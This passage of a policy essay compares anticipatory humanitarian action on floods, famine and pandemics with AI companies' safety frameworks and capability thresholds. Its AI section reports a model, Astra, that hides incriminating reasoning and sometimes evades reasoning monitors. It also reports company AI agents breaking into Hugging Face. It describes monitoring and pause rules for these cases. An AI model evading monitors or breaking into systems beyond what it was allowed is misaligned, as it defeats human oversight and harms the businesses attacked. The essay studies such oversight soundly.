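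Punishing only delay could make people act too readily. Bailey discusses a proposal to make one person in each lead agency answerable for responding to warnings, with dismissal as the penalty in the worst cases. He worries that these people would overreact to protect themselves. At an AI company, such a person might stop every test at the first odd reading, until engineers began to ignore the alerts or switch them off. A fairer rule would judge decisions to act and decisions to wait by what was known at the time. Executives would not be blamed for stopping a release for good reasons, even if the danger turned out not to be real, but they would have to explain why they ignored a strong warning, even if nothing went wrong.

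## Agreeing triggers, actions and money in advance

Making the decision before the warning arrives can also reduce delay. In anticipatory action, donors and aid agencies agree on a trigger in advance and release aid when a forecast crosses it, before the crisis peaks. A scheme needs a forecast model, a trigger, a plan that names who will do what, and money that a donor has already committed. Somalia had good forecasts in 2011 but lacked the rest, so every warning led to a new argument about whether to pay. AI companies make similar conditional commitments in their safety frameworks.

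### The Bangladesh floods of 2020

The Jamuna River floods parts of northern Bangladesh almost every summer. In June 2020, UN agencies wrote a plan for the next severe flood, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), and the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved it on 26 June. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, and Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, describe what happened next:

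| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | A ten-day forecast gives a better than even chance of a flow that occurs about once in five years, lasting three days. This is the "readiness" trigger, and the UN's emergency fund allocates the money within four hours. |
| 4–11 July | WFP telephones households on existing aid lists to check their details. |
| 11 July | The government's five-day forecast shows the river passing 20.35 metres at the Bahadurabad gauge. This is the "activation" trigger, which commits WFP to paying. |
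| 14 July | The river passes 20.35 metres, a day earlier than forecast. More than half of the households receive their cash. |
| 16 July | The river peaks at the gauge. |
| 15–30 July | The remaining households receive their cash. |

The fund released $5.2 million, according to the United Nations' *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities in Bangladesh before peak flooding hits*. It could act quickly because officials had written the approval letters beforehand. WFP sent 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for about two weeks' food, to each of 23,434 households, or roughly $1.2 million in total. Households received the money an average of seven days before the water peaked in their area, whereas in 2019 the fund's cash arrived 100 days after the peak.

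To save time, WFP used only one mobile-money company. About 41 percent of the 40,000 households it had aimed to reach got nothing, many because they had no active account with that company.

The designers started from the level at which water enters houses and people have to leave, about 20.5 metres, which the river reaches roughly once in ten years. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so they set the trigger 15 centimetres lower, at 20.35 metres, to avoid missing a severe flood when the forecast is slightly low.

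The readiness trigger is much less reliable. Hassan's reconstruction of floods since 1987 found five readiness alarms, only two of which led to activation. Three other floods reached the activation level with no readiness alarm. The plan allows for both mistakes. A false readiness alarm leads to preparations but no payments to households, and the five-day forecast can release the money even if the ten-day forecast missed the flood.

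The river is also changing. It passed the activation level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, possibly because of climate change or silt in the channel. A trigger meant for exceptional floods could soon release money in most years, so the designers will have to revise it or find more money.

### When acting early pays

A trigger based on a forecast also needs a probability at which to act. The cost–loss rule, a standard tool in weather forecasting, gives one:

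act when the probability of a crisis > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would avert

If acting costs 1 and would avert a loss of 4, it pays whenever the chance of a crisis is above 25 percent. An alarm that is right one time in three is worth acting on, because three responses cost 3 and avert a loss of 4. The thresholds of 33 percent for Wajir and 13 percent for southern Ethiopia come from the same rule.

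The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The forecast probabilities are accurate.
- Costs and losses are in the same units, which means putting a value on lives.
- Whoever decides counts everyone's losses, not just their own.
- There is enough money to act on every alarm that passes the test.
- A false alarm wastes only the cost of the response and doesn't make people ignore the next one.
- The choice is between acting now and never acting.

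The last assumption is usually false, because donors who miss the chance to act early normally send aid later. Suppose late aid also costs 1 but averts a loss of only 3. If the chance of a crisis is p, acting early is worth 4p − 1 on average. Waiting is worth 3p − p, or 2p, because donors who wait pay only if the crisis comes. Acting early is then better only when p is above 50 percent, twice the original threshold.

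The threshold can be lower when acting on a false alarm still does some good. Pople and colleagues point out that cash sent to poor families helps them even if there is no flood. If that benefit is worth half the cost of a false alarm, the threshold in the original example falls to (1 − 0.5) ÷ (4 − 0.5), or 14 percent. Shipping grain overseas that turns out not to be needed recovers much less of its cost.

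### Is early cash better than late cash?

Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fast Action for Floods*, using randomised trials in Nepal in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024. They assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive money either early or late. Households got the same sum either way, about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. The late groups waited about six weeks after the flood peak in Nepal and a month in Bangladesh, where a third group waited two months.

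Before the late groups were due their money, the early groups were doing better:

| Measure, both countries combined | Difference in the early group |
|---|---|
| Variety of diet (Food Consumption Score) | 2.4% higher (p = 0.06) |
| Skipping meals and similar measures (reduced Coping Strategies Index) | 6.8% lower |
| Anxiety and depression | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Life satisfaction | 0.18 standard deviations higher |

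Once the late groups had their money, most of the differences disappeared. The third group in Bangladesh, which had received nothing, helps to rule out the possibility that the early cash had worn off. About six weeks after the early payment, the early group was still eating better than this third group. By the last survey, the only clear difference in food or mental health was a 4 percent lower coping score in Bangladesh.

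Families who got cash early therefore had a better few weeks and were no worse off later. This matters to people who would otherwise have skipped meals, but it does not prevent a disaster. It also suggests that late cash can achieve much of what early cash does, so a flood must be more likely before acting early is worthwhile. The trials can't show how much money early schemes send to the wrong places, because the researchers chose all the recipients before the floods.

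The "early" cash also arrived at different times in the two countries. In Bangladesh, it started arriving two days before the river peaked. In Nepal, it started arriving two days after the peak, too late for anyone to use it to prepare.

Pople and colleagues' evaluation of the 2020 scheme also found mostly modest effects, and its design is weaker. They compared 6,803 households that WFP had selected for cash with 2,235 that WFP had excluded from the same lists, mostly because of the mobile-money problem. Ten to twelve weeks later, about 84 percent of children in the paid households had eaten three meals the day before, compared with 80 percent in the unpaid ones. Life satisfaction was 2.4 out of 10 in the paid households and 2.0 in the unpaid ones. In a smaller survey five months after the payment, about 11 percent of paid households remembered an adult going a whole day without food during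 the flood, compared with 29 percent of unpaid households.

Some of this difference may have existed before the payments, because people with working accounts were slightly better educated and the researchers had no earlier data on income. The unpaid group also received no later cash from the scheme, so the comparison is mostly between cash and no cash. Borrowing didn't change significantly. Adults' diets were no better at the first survey but were better at the second, by which time the gains in children's meals and life satisfaction had gone.

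Households that received money were more likely to prepare for the flood. About 21 percent moved their livestock to safety, compared with 17 percent of other households. The money may have paid for the move, or people may have taken its arrival as a sign that a serious flood was coming. If the second explanation is right, a convincing text message might have had part of the same effect at almost no cost.

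A randomised trial of anticipatory cash transfers to herders in Mongolia found no significant effect across the whole group (Mogge, Röckert and Krähnert, 2025, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters*). The herders received an average of $236 during the severe winter of 2020–21 (Kraehnert, Mogge and Roeckert, 2025, *Anticipatory humanitarian cash transfers in the context of weather disasters*). Those who started with smaller herds did keep more animals and eat more of their own livestock products. A payment of this size probably matters little to a family with hundreds of animals, so schemes may get better results by concentrating on poorer people.

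All this evidence comes from weather disasters, and Bangladesh has unusually accurate river forecasts. Christian and colleagues cite a study of early drought payments in Niger that found similar results. We know much less about acting early on a famine caused by war, where agencies may be unable to deliver any aid.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank wanted money that would be ready before the next outbreak spread. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds to private investors and bought another $105 million of cover from insurers. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money and the Bank would give it to poor countries. In return, investors received high interest, 6.9 percentage points above a standard bank lending rate on the safer bonds and 11.5 points above it on the riskier ones. Australia, Germany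 and Japan helped pay for this.

Ebola returned to the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people, but the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) explains that an Ebola outbreak had to kill at least 20 people in each of two countries before the bonds would pay, and this one stayed almost entirely in the Congo. Under that rule, a health service that contained an outbreak within its own borders would get no money from the bonds.

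The conditions for a coronavirus, listed in the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), were even more complicated. All of them had to hold:

- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries that could borrow from the Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases in the Bank's borrowing countries.

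The 12-week condition alone ruled out any payment for Covid-19 before late March 2020, counting from the first reports on 31 December. An outbreak that doubles every two weeks grows 64-fold in 12 weeks. WHO called Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March, but the outbreak had not yet met the growth condition. An outside firm calculated growth over two-week periods, and the first period to qualify ended on 13 April. The firm reported this on 16 April, and on 27 April the Bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. All of the money had reached them by 30 September.

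The Bank defends the timing by noting that the world's poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the bonds paid out, 0.62 percent of the global total. Those counts were probably low partly because the countries could do few tests, but the money did reach many of them before the worst of the pandemic. However, the Bank's president had said in 2017 that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola. The rules also barred spending on preparedness and gave nothing to countries that an outbreak hadn't yet reached, so the bonds couldn't have paid for the earliest and cheapest action.

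Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Bloomberg in a report carried by Insurance Journal that the triggers had to be late and complex to make a payout less likely. Investors will accept a lower interest rate if they are less likely to lose their money, but a country facing an outbreak needs a sensitive trigger. *Consider inequality*, a commentary on the pandemic, notes that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions.

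Donors got back more than the $107.2 million they paid in premiums. Jonas objects that the Bank already had billions in emergency funds and didn't need to buy insurance. The Bank let the scheme lapse in July 2020. Clarke, in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, called this a major step backwards and wanted a better version instead. His argument is stronger for committing money in advance than for raising it from investors, because a donor that sets aside its own money can choose an earlier trigger without paying investors extra interest.

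### Malawi's missing drought

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, sells drought insurance to governments. Its software uses satellite rainfall data to estimate crop losses, then the number of people who will need help. If that number is high enough, the government gets a payment without waiting for a harvest survey.

Malawi paid about $4.7 million for drought insurance for the 2015–16 season. The rains were poor, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of disaster. Official assessments found that more than 6.5 million people, well over a third of the population, would need food aid. The insurer's model estimated the number at about 21,000, which was far too low for a payout.

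Malawi objected, and the insurer investigated. The model was based on maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many farmers had switched to varieties that take about 90. Faster-maturing maize needs water at different times, so the model was checking for rain in the wrong weeks. After correcting this, the insurer agreed in November to pay $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the declaration, and came to about $1.25 for each person in need.

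Asking farmers what they had planted would have exposed the mistake before the season ended, but nobody was required to ask because the policy depended on the model's output. Malawi recovered its money only because officials had an independent count of hungry people that could not be reconciled with the model's figure of 21,000.

### The gap between the trigger and the harm

Insurers call this problem basis risk, the gap between what a trigger measures and the harm that occurs. It can leave people without help in a disaster, as in Malawi, or send money where there is none. Better data about the trigger doesn't necessarily help. Malawi's estimate would have been wrong even with perfect rainfall figures.

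Bangladesh had a milder case in 2020. A flood wave passed 20.35 metres on 29 June but stayed above that level for only 39 hours, and the UN plan required a forecast of 72 hours. Families whose homes flooded that week got nothing from the plan until the larger flood in July. The Bangladesh Red Crescent had a separate plan based on the same gauge, and a forecast on 24 June had already set off its preparations. Two reasonable triggers can therefore start action at different times on the same river.

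The July payments mostly went to the right places. In a survey of beneficiaries after the flood, about 81 percent said it had affected them severely and 18 percent slightly. Because the survey covered only beneficiaries, it provides little evidence about flooded families who never made the list.

For drought, designers can reduce basis risk by using a forecast of hunger as well as one of rainfall. The Red Cross's 2024 plan for Somalia requires both forecasts to cross a threshold. This guards against paying out for a dry spell that harms nobody, but as with the famine criteria, requiring two signs makes it easier to miss a real crisis, such as hunger caused by war in a wet year.

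Hunger forecasts also differ from one another. In *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues compared FEWS NET's and the IPC's projections for Somalia from 2017 to 2025. The two services largely agreed about current conditions, but FEWS NET projected Emergency and Famine much more often, so a trigger designed for one service's projections would fire too often or too rarely with the other's. This mattered in 2025, when FEWS NET went offline and agencies had to consider a substitute at short notice. Both services also tended to project worse hunger than analysts later found, although aid that arrived in between may explain some of the difference.

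### Automatic triggers or expert judgement?

The best argument for automatic triggers is that they remove the reasons for delay that Bailey found among donors. An official who pays for a false alarm under an agreed rule has followed policy, so nobody can accuse them of panicking. Bailey also advises donor governments to explain their early action plans to parliament in advance, so that politicians are less surprised when some of the money turns out to be unnecessary. Automatic triggers also help agencies prepare, because the agencies know how much money they will get and what for.

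A fixed rule also makes it harder for a government to favour its allies or deny a crisis. The designers of the pandemic bonds wanted this protection. But politics and money can still influence how the rule is written, and a bad rule stays in force until the contract ends.

Experts can respond to things that the designers didn't foresee. The pandemic scheme had a separate pot of donors' money that a committee could spend as it saw fit, and $61.4 million of it went to fighting Ebola in the Congo while the bonds paid nothing. In Malawi, the payout depended on people overruling the model. But a committee can find reasons to wait, as donors did over Somalia, and its members may have interests of their own. Some lawyers suggested letting socially minded investors vote on whether pandemic bonds should pay out, but those investors would be poor judges of whether there is an emergency because they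 would lose money by voting yes.

The Bangladesh scheme used both methods. The five-day forecast couldn't show whether the river would stay high for three days, so the monitoring team checked other models before confirming the trigger. Once the team had confirmed it, agencies could start work immediately. The UN's senior official in the country could call a meeting to coordinate the work, but agencies didn't need approval from the meeting to begin.

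For cash aid, a sensible compromise is to let the trigger release a limited sum automatically. Experts could add to that sum, or release money when the trigger has missed a crisis, but they could not block the automatic payment. Some money will be paid out on false alarms, but poor families will still benefit from it, and delay has done much more damage than false alarms in the cases described here. Some responses, such as closing a border, cause serious harm if the alarm is false. For those, experts should be able to stop the response as well as start it, with a short deadline for deciding.

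## What an AI alert obliges anyone to do

The World Food Programme was committed to paying once the forecast for the Jamuna River passed 20.35 metres. When an AI model crosses a capability threshold, its developer is supposed to do what its own frontier safety framework promises, and nobody outside the company has to do anything. California can fine a company for breaking its framework, but the company can rewrite the promises in it.

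### What three developers promise

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's leaders, with a Responsible Scaling Officer overseeing the policy | The company's leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse them | An internal governance body |
| What must be in place | A strong argument that the risk is low, published in a Risk Report | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case, which is a written argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable |
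| What has to wait | Nothing automatically, though the company may pause | Release at High; development as well at Critical | Broad release |

The Google DeepMind column relies partly on an outside summary, ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff also act before a model reaches a critical level, assessing the risk at the lower tracked levels and adding safeguards in proportion to it.

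Anthropic has changed its promise the most. In its February 2026 rewrite, it dropped its original commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready, partly because it had concluded that one company could hardly meet the highest security requirements alone. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Its managers are therefore allowed to pause but not obliged to, and Bailey's aid officials were likewise allowed to act early.

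OpenAI's promise has an exception. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for this exception is that holding back a model prevents little harm if attackers can already get the same help from an unguarded one. But a company that only has to be safer than its weakest rival can lower its standards each time that rival does. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

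### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not shown that the model had crossed that threshold.

The safeguards took effect on the day of release. Anthropic could move this quickly because it had described its plans seven months earlier, in October 2024. The plans included software to check requests and answers in real time, slower checks to catch what that software missed, and a procedure for responding when somebody found a way around the checks. The company also planned to require more than one person to authorise access to the model's weights, to protect them from theft.

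Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed what its new security standard required. The standard already exempted Anthropic from protecting against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor, and protecting against a skilled employee is very hard. But a company that can change a requirement days before it applies is under less pressure than WFP was after the river forecast came in.

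In another uncertain case, in February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Publishing a report is much less burdensome than delaying a release, so it makes sense to require one on weaker evidence.

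### Twenty-seven days at OpenAI

OpenAI's response to its Astra model is the best-documented case of a company acting on a threshold:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Began pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules. |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, was still on hold. |
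| 28 August | Restarted that run under the new rules. |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra. |

The first notice, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), also committed the company to monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and to working with government agencies on tests. OpenAI gave the formal rating only on 1 September, by which time it already considered its safeguards good enough for release. Most of the useful work followed the earlier, weaker finding that Critical was possible, and waiting for certainty would have delayed that work by 25 days.

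The threshold wasn't the only reason the work stopped. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and its September post links this pause to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was probably more willing to slow down because its agents had just broken into another business, so we can't tell from Astra how it would respond to a bad test result without a recent incident.

In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to approved testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

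But OpenAI's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, became a less reliable safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls that reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules, which is encouraging if the tests for this can be trusted.

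### An alarm that stops work by default

After the breach, OpenAI wrote a much more specific rule for alarms during training and testing, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If an agent has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

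This rule calls for a pause when there is doubt. It would have required the staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June to prove the alert was false. It also limits the damage done while people hesitate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took nearly 300 actions an hour for two and a half days, so stopping them within an hour would have prevented almost all of those actions.

The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of what the activity it watches uses. It also still depends on people following an expectation while their colleagues wait to get back to work. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described stricter measures. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway.

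Capability thresholds have no equally clear rule. It is easy to check afterwards whether someone followed the rule "Pause within 30 minutes unless you can show that the alarm is false," but not whether they followed "Sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm."

### Pairing each indicator with a control

Stelling and colleagues designed their assessment, published in December 2025, to find this kind of gap. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave reasons and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

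| Part of the assessment | Median company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Treating them with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. This is good evidence that companies could promise more, especially on governance, without inventing new practices.

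The frameworks concentrate on a few dangerous capabilities chosen in advance, such as hacking and weapons. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. A famine service that watched only rainfall would similarly miss signs of famine from other causes.

The assessment's main remedy is to pair a key risk indicator, which measures the danger, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level, or the company pauses. The two levels should come from a calculation showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

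Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts a year to use a model for serious attacks, and one in 1,000 would succeed without safeguards, resulting in 100 attacks. If the company will accept only one attack a year, its safeguards must block 99 percent of attempts. If the next model doubles the criminals' success rate, the safeguards must block 99.5 percent, letting through half as many attempts as before. The company could promise "strong safeguards" for both models without committing to that improvement.

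For Astra, OpenAI published the refusal rate of 91.5 percent, but not the rate that a Critical model has to reach. Refusals are only one of several layers, so the figure doesn't mean that 8.5 percent of attacks would get through. But without the required rate, outsiders can't tell whether the model passed comfortably, barely or not at all. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, similarly argues that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

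SaferAI, which ran the assessment, compared the frameworks with a standard that one of the assessment's researchers had helped to write, and a different standard might have produced a different ranking. Several companies have also revised their policies since. But the finding about vague language doesn't depend on the scoring. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who could veto a release.

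This vagueness also weakens California's law. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A company that promised only to "consider" a pause can comply by considering one. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the EU, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. Those practices may be harder to enforce.

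### Amodei's plan for a compulsory response

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation on 30 November 2026 that would take some of these decisions away from companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but argues that developers need to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises the five parts of the plan, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

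- **Risk assessments** each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Compulsory testing** by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators** who work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- **A waiting period** before a much more capable model can help to build the next one.
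- **Capability thresholds** that block training or release unless safety and security have improved to match.

The last of these would write the pairing of indicators and controls into law. The waiting period, by contrast, would not depend on anyone finding danger. Every sufficiently large advance would trigger it, so nobody would have to take the blame for calling a halt.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes this to pressure from investors and competitors. Suppose a company normally takes 120 days to produce each new model with the help of the last one, or about three models a year. If work stopped completely during the wait, 14 days would reduce that to 2.7 models a year, and 60 to 90 days would reduce it to between 1.7 and 2. The real effect would be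 smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. A two-week wait therefore barely slows the cycle, though it gives testers some time with a new model.

Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. These steps are a bigger sacrifice than the 14-day wait. But Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

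Anthropic's earlier legislative draft was much weaker. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a version leaked in October would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as replying that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, because a draft sent to Congress tends to become the starting point for compromise.

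The power to block a model also depends on what happens when the tester misses its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a different proposal, which would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI would have no power to block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the opposite default, and a law could copy it by holding a release until the evaluation is done. To prevent endless delay, the law could also require the agency to give reasons for any extension.

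### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Critics who want strict regulation share this suspicion. Responding to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supported regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

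The plan contains some protection against this. Small companies would be exempt until they approached the frontier, so the plan wouldn't stop a start-up from entering the market. The waiting period would also slow the leading company most and give its rivals time to catch up. But the leading companies have a clearer advantage in paying for compliance, because a 20 percent charge for monitoring is easier to afford for a company with large revenues than for one that has just reached the frontier.

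Companies are more likely to capture a rule through its details. A company that helps to write a threshold can place it just above its own next model, or choose a test on which its models look safe. The billion-dollar limit in the leaked draft, for example, would have left most decisions with the developers. Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason to have somebody else choose the numbers, but it hardly justifies rejecting a waiting period or a power to block training.

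VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called on the same day for strict limits on AI. Congress has done little so far, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

### What AI lacks compared with the Bangladesh plan

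| | Bangladesh floods, 2020 | Dangerous AI capabilities, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A forecast of 20.35 metres at one gauge | A written threshold, which the developer interprets |
| Plan | Who gets cash, how much and how | Specific for alarms during training at OpenAI; mostly general for capability thresholds |
| Committed resources | $5.2 million, allocated within four hours | Staff and computing power that the developer moves when it decides to |
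| Decision-maker | A monitoring team confirms the trigger, and agencies start without further approval | Company leaders, who can also change the rule |

Triggers are the most developed part. The Astra case shows that a company will sometimes act when a threshold may have been crossed, which is better than waiting for proof.

Companies also have decision-makers, but few of their frameworks name one whose main job is to manage risk. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Even where a team exists, outsiders may not know what authority it has. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether, in July, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported that it had, but OpenAI says the team remains.

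Resources are the weakest part. After the breach, OpenAI had to rebuild its research systems while work was on hold, at what it called "great cost". Anthropic is now moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Both companies found the staff once they decided to, but a budget agreed in advance would have made that decision easier, as it did for WFP.

The Bangladesh plan paid families in the path of the flood, but nobody has set aside money for the people an attack would hurt. OpenAI's notice of 7 August led to safeguards on the model and tests with government agencies, but it gave a hospital with outdated software no money, engineers or instructions. The hospital had 27 days before the release, long enough to install every update already available.

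A government could agree in advance to pay for emergency security updates at hospitals and water companies whenever a developer reports that it can't rule out Critical. The updates wouldn't stop attacks that use unknown flaws. But a false alarm would waste little of the money, because the same updates protect against ordinary criminals, just as cash helps a poor family even if the predicted flood doesn't come.

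## Who controls the warning

If a fund for hospital security updates pays out only when an AI developer reports danger, the developer controls the payout. Famine warning has a similar weakness, because a warning may embarrass the government that funds the analysts or the government of the hungry population. The IPC has rules to protect its findings from both governments.

### The Famine Review Committee

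An ordinary IPC classification needs the agreement of a country's working group, which includes the government. This makes it hard for one member to invent a crisis, but it also lets a member who wants to hide a crisis hold out for a milder phase.

For famine, the IPC adds a Famine Review Committee of independent experts on food, nutrition and mortality. According to IPC's fact sheet, any of these events can start a review:

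- The working group concludes that at least one area is in famine.
- The working group can't agree on whether there is a famine.
- The IPC's central office is concerned about famine conditions.
- One of the IPC's global partners formally requests a review.

A government that blocks agreement in the working group can trigger the review it wanted to avoid. A technical team first checks the working group's analysis and identifies the main problems. The committee then examines the evidence, decides whether a famine classification is plausible and publishes a report. Readers who disagree can see in the report how the committee weighed each survey.

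The committee also rejects claims of famine, as it did for two districts in Yemen. In June 2024 it reviewed a FEWS NET analysis that had found famine possible, and perhaps likely, in northern Gaza that spring. The committee judged the evidence too uncertain to support that finding and published its reasons.

However, the committee has no surveyors of its own. It can judge only the evidence that other people were able to collect.

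### The northern Gaza alert

On 23 December 2024, FEWS NET warned that famine was imminent in north Gaza under what it called Israel's "near-total blockade". It withdrew the alert within days because USAID, its funder, asked it to. Knickmeyer (2024) set out the arguments on both sides in *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*.

Jacob Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the data "outdated and inaccurate". His main objection was that nobody knew how many of the 65,000 to 75,000 people thought to be in the area had recently fled. FEWS NET had already said in the alert that its assessment would hold even if only 10,000 remained.

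The forecast helps explain that answer. FEWS NET expected deaths from hunger and related illness to reach between 2 and 15 a day at some point from January to March. The famine threshold is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day, which means 2 deaths a day among 10,000 people and 15 among 75,000. The forecast range is therefore what we would get by applying that one rate to the smallest and largest plausible populations. On this reading, uncertainty about the population affected the expected number of deaths more than it affected whether there would be a famine.

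But the population also affects how long the available food will last. Only about a dozen trucks of food and water had got through since roughly October. If each carried 20 tonnes of food and a person needs half a kilo a day, the deliveries would feed 75,000 people for about six days or 10,000 people for nearly seven weeks. An analyst who overestimated the population could therefore overestimate how quickly people were starving.

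USAID said it had reviewed the report before publication, found discrepancies in the population estimates and other data, and asked FEWS NET to explain how they affected the forecast. It said it sent these comments before Lew spoke out, and that FEWS NET published without resolving them. If so, the dispute began as ordinary technical review. FEWS NET didn't answer the Associated Press's questions, so only USAID's account of the exchange is public.

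Scott Paul of the charity Oxfam America took no position on the data but accused Lew of using political power to undermine an expert agency. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, thought USAID was letting the Biden administration's political worries interfere. The United States, Israel's main military backer, had warned that it might restrict its support if Israel didn't let in more aid, but had recently decided not to restrict it.

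Both criticisms can be right. The population figures were uncertain, and the US government had a strong interest in there being no famine. The withdrawal is harder to defend than the objections, because USAID, which paid for the analysis, settled the argument by itself. It could have published its comments alongside the alert, or asked for an independent review like the one that had gone against FEWS NET in June.

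The Famine Review Committee had issued a similar warning on 8 November, saying there was a strong likelihood that famine was imminent in parts of northern Gaza. That warning stayed public. We can't use later events to judge the FEWS NET forecast, because a ceasefire in January let in much more food.

### FEWS NET's closure and return

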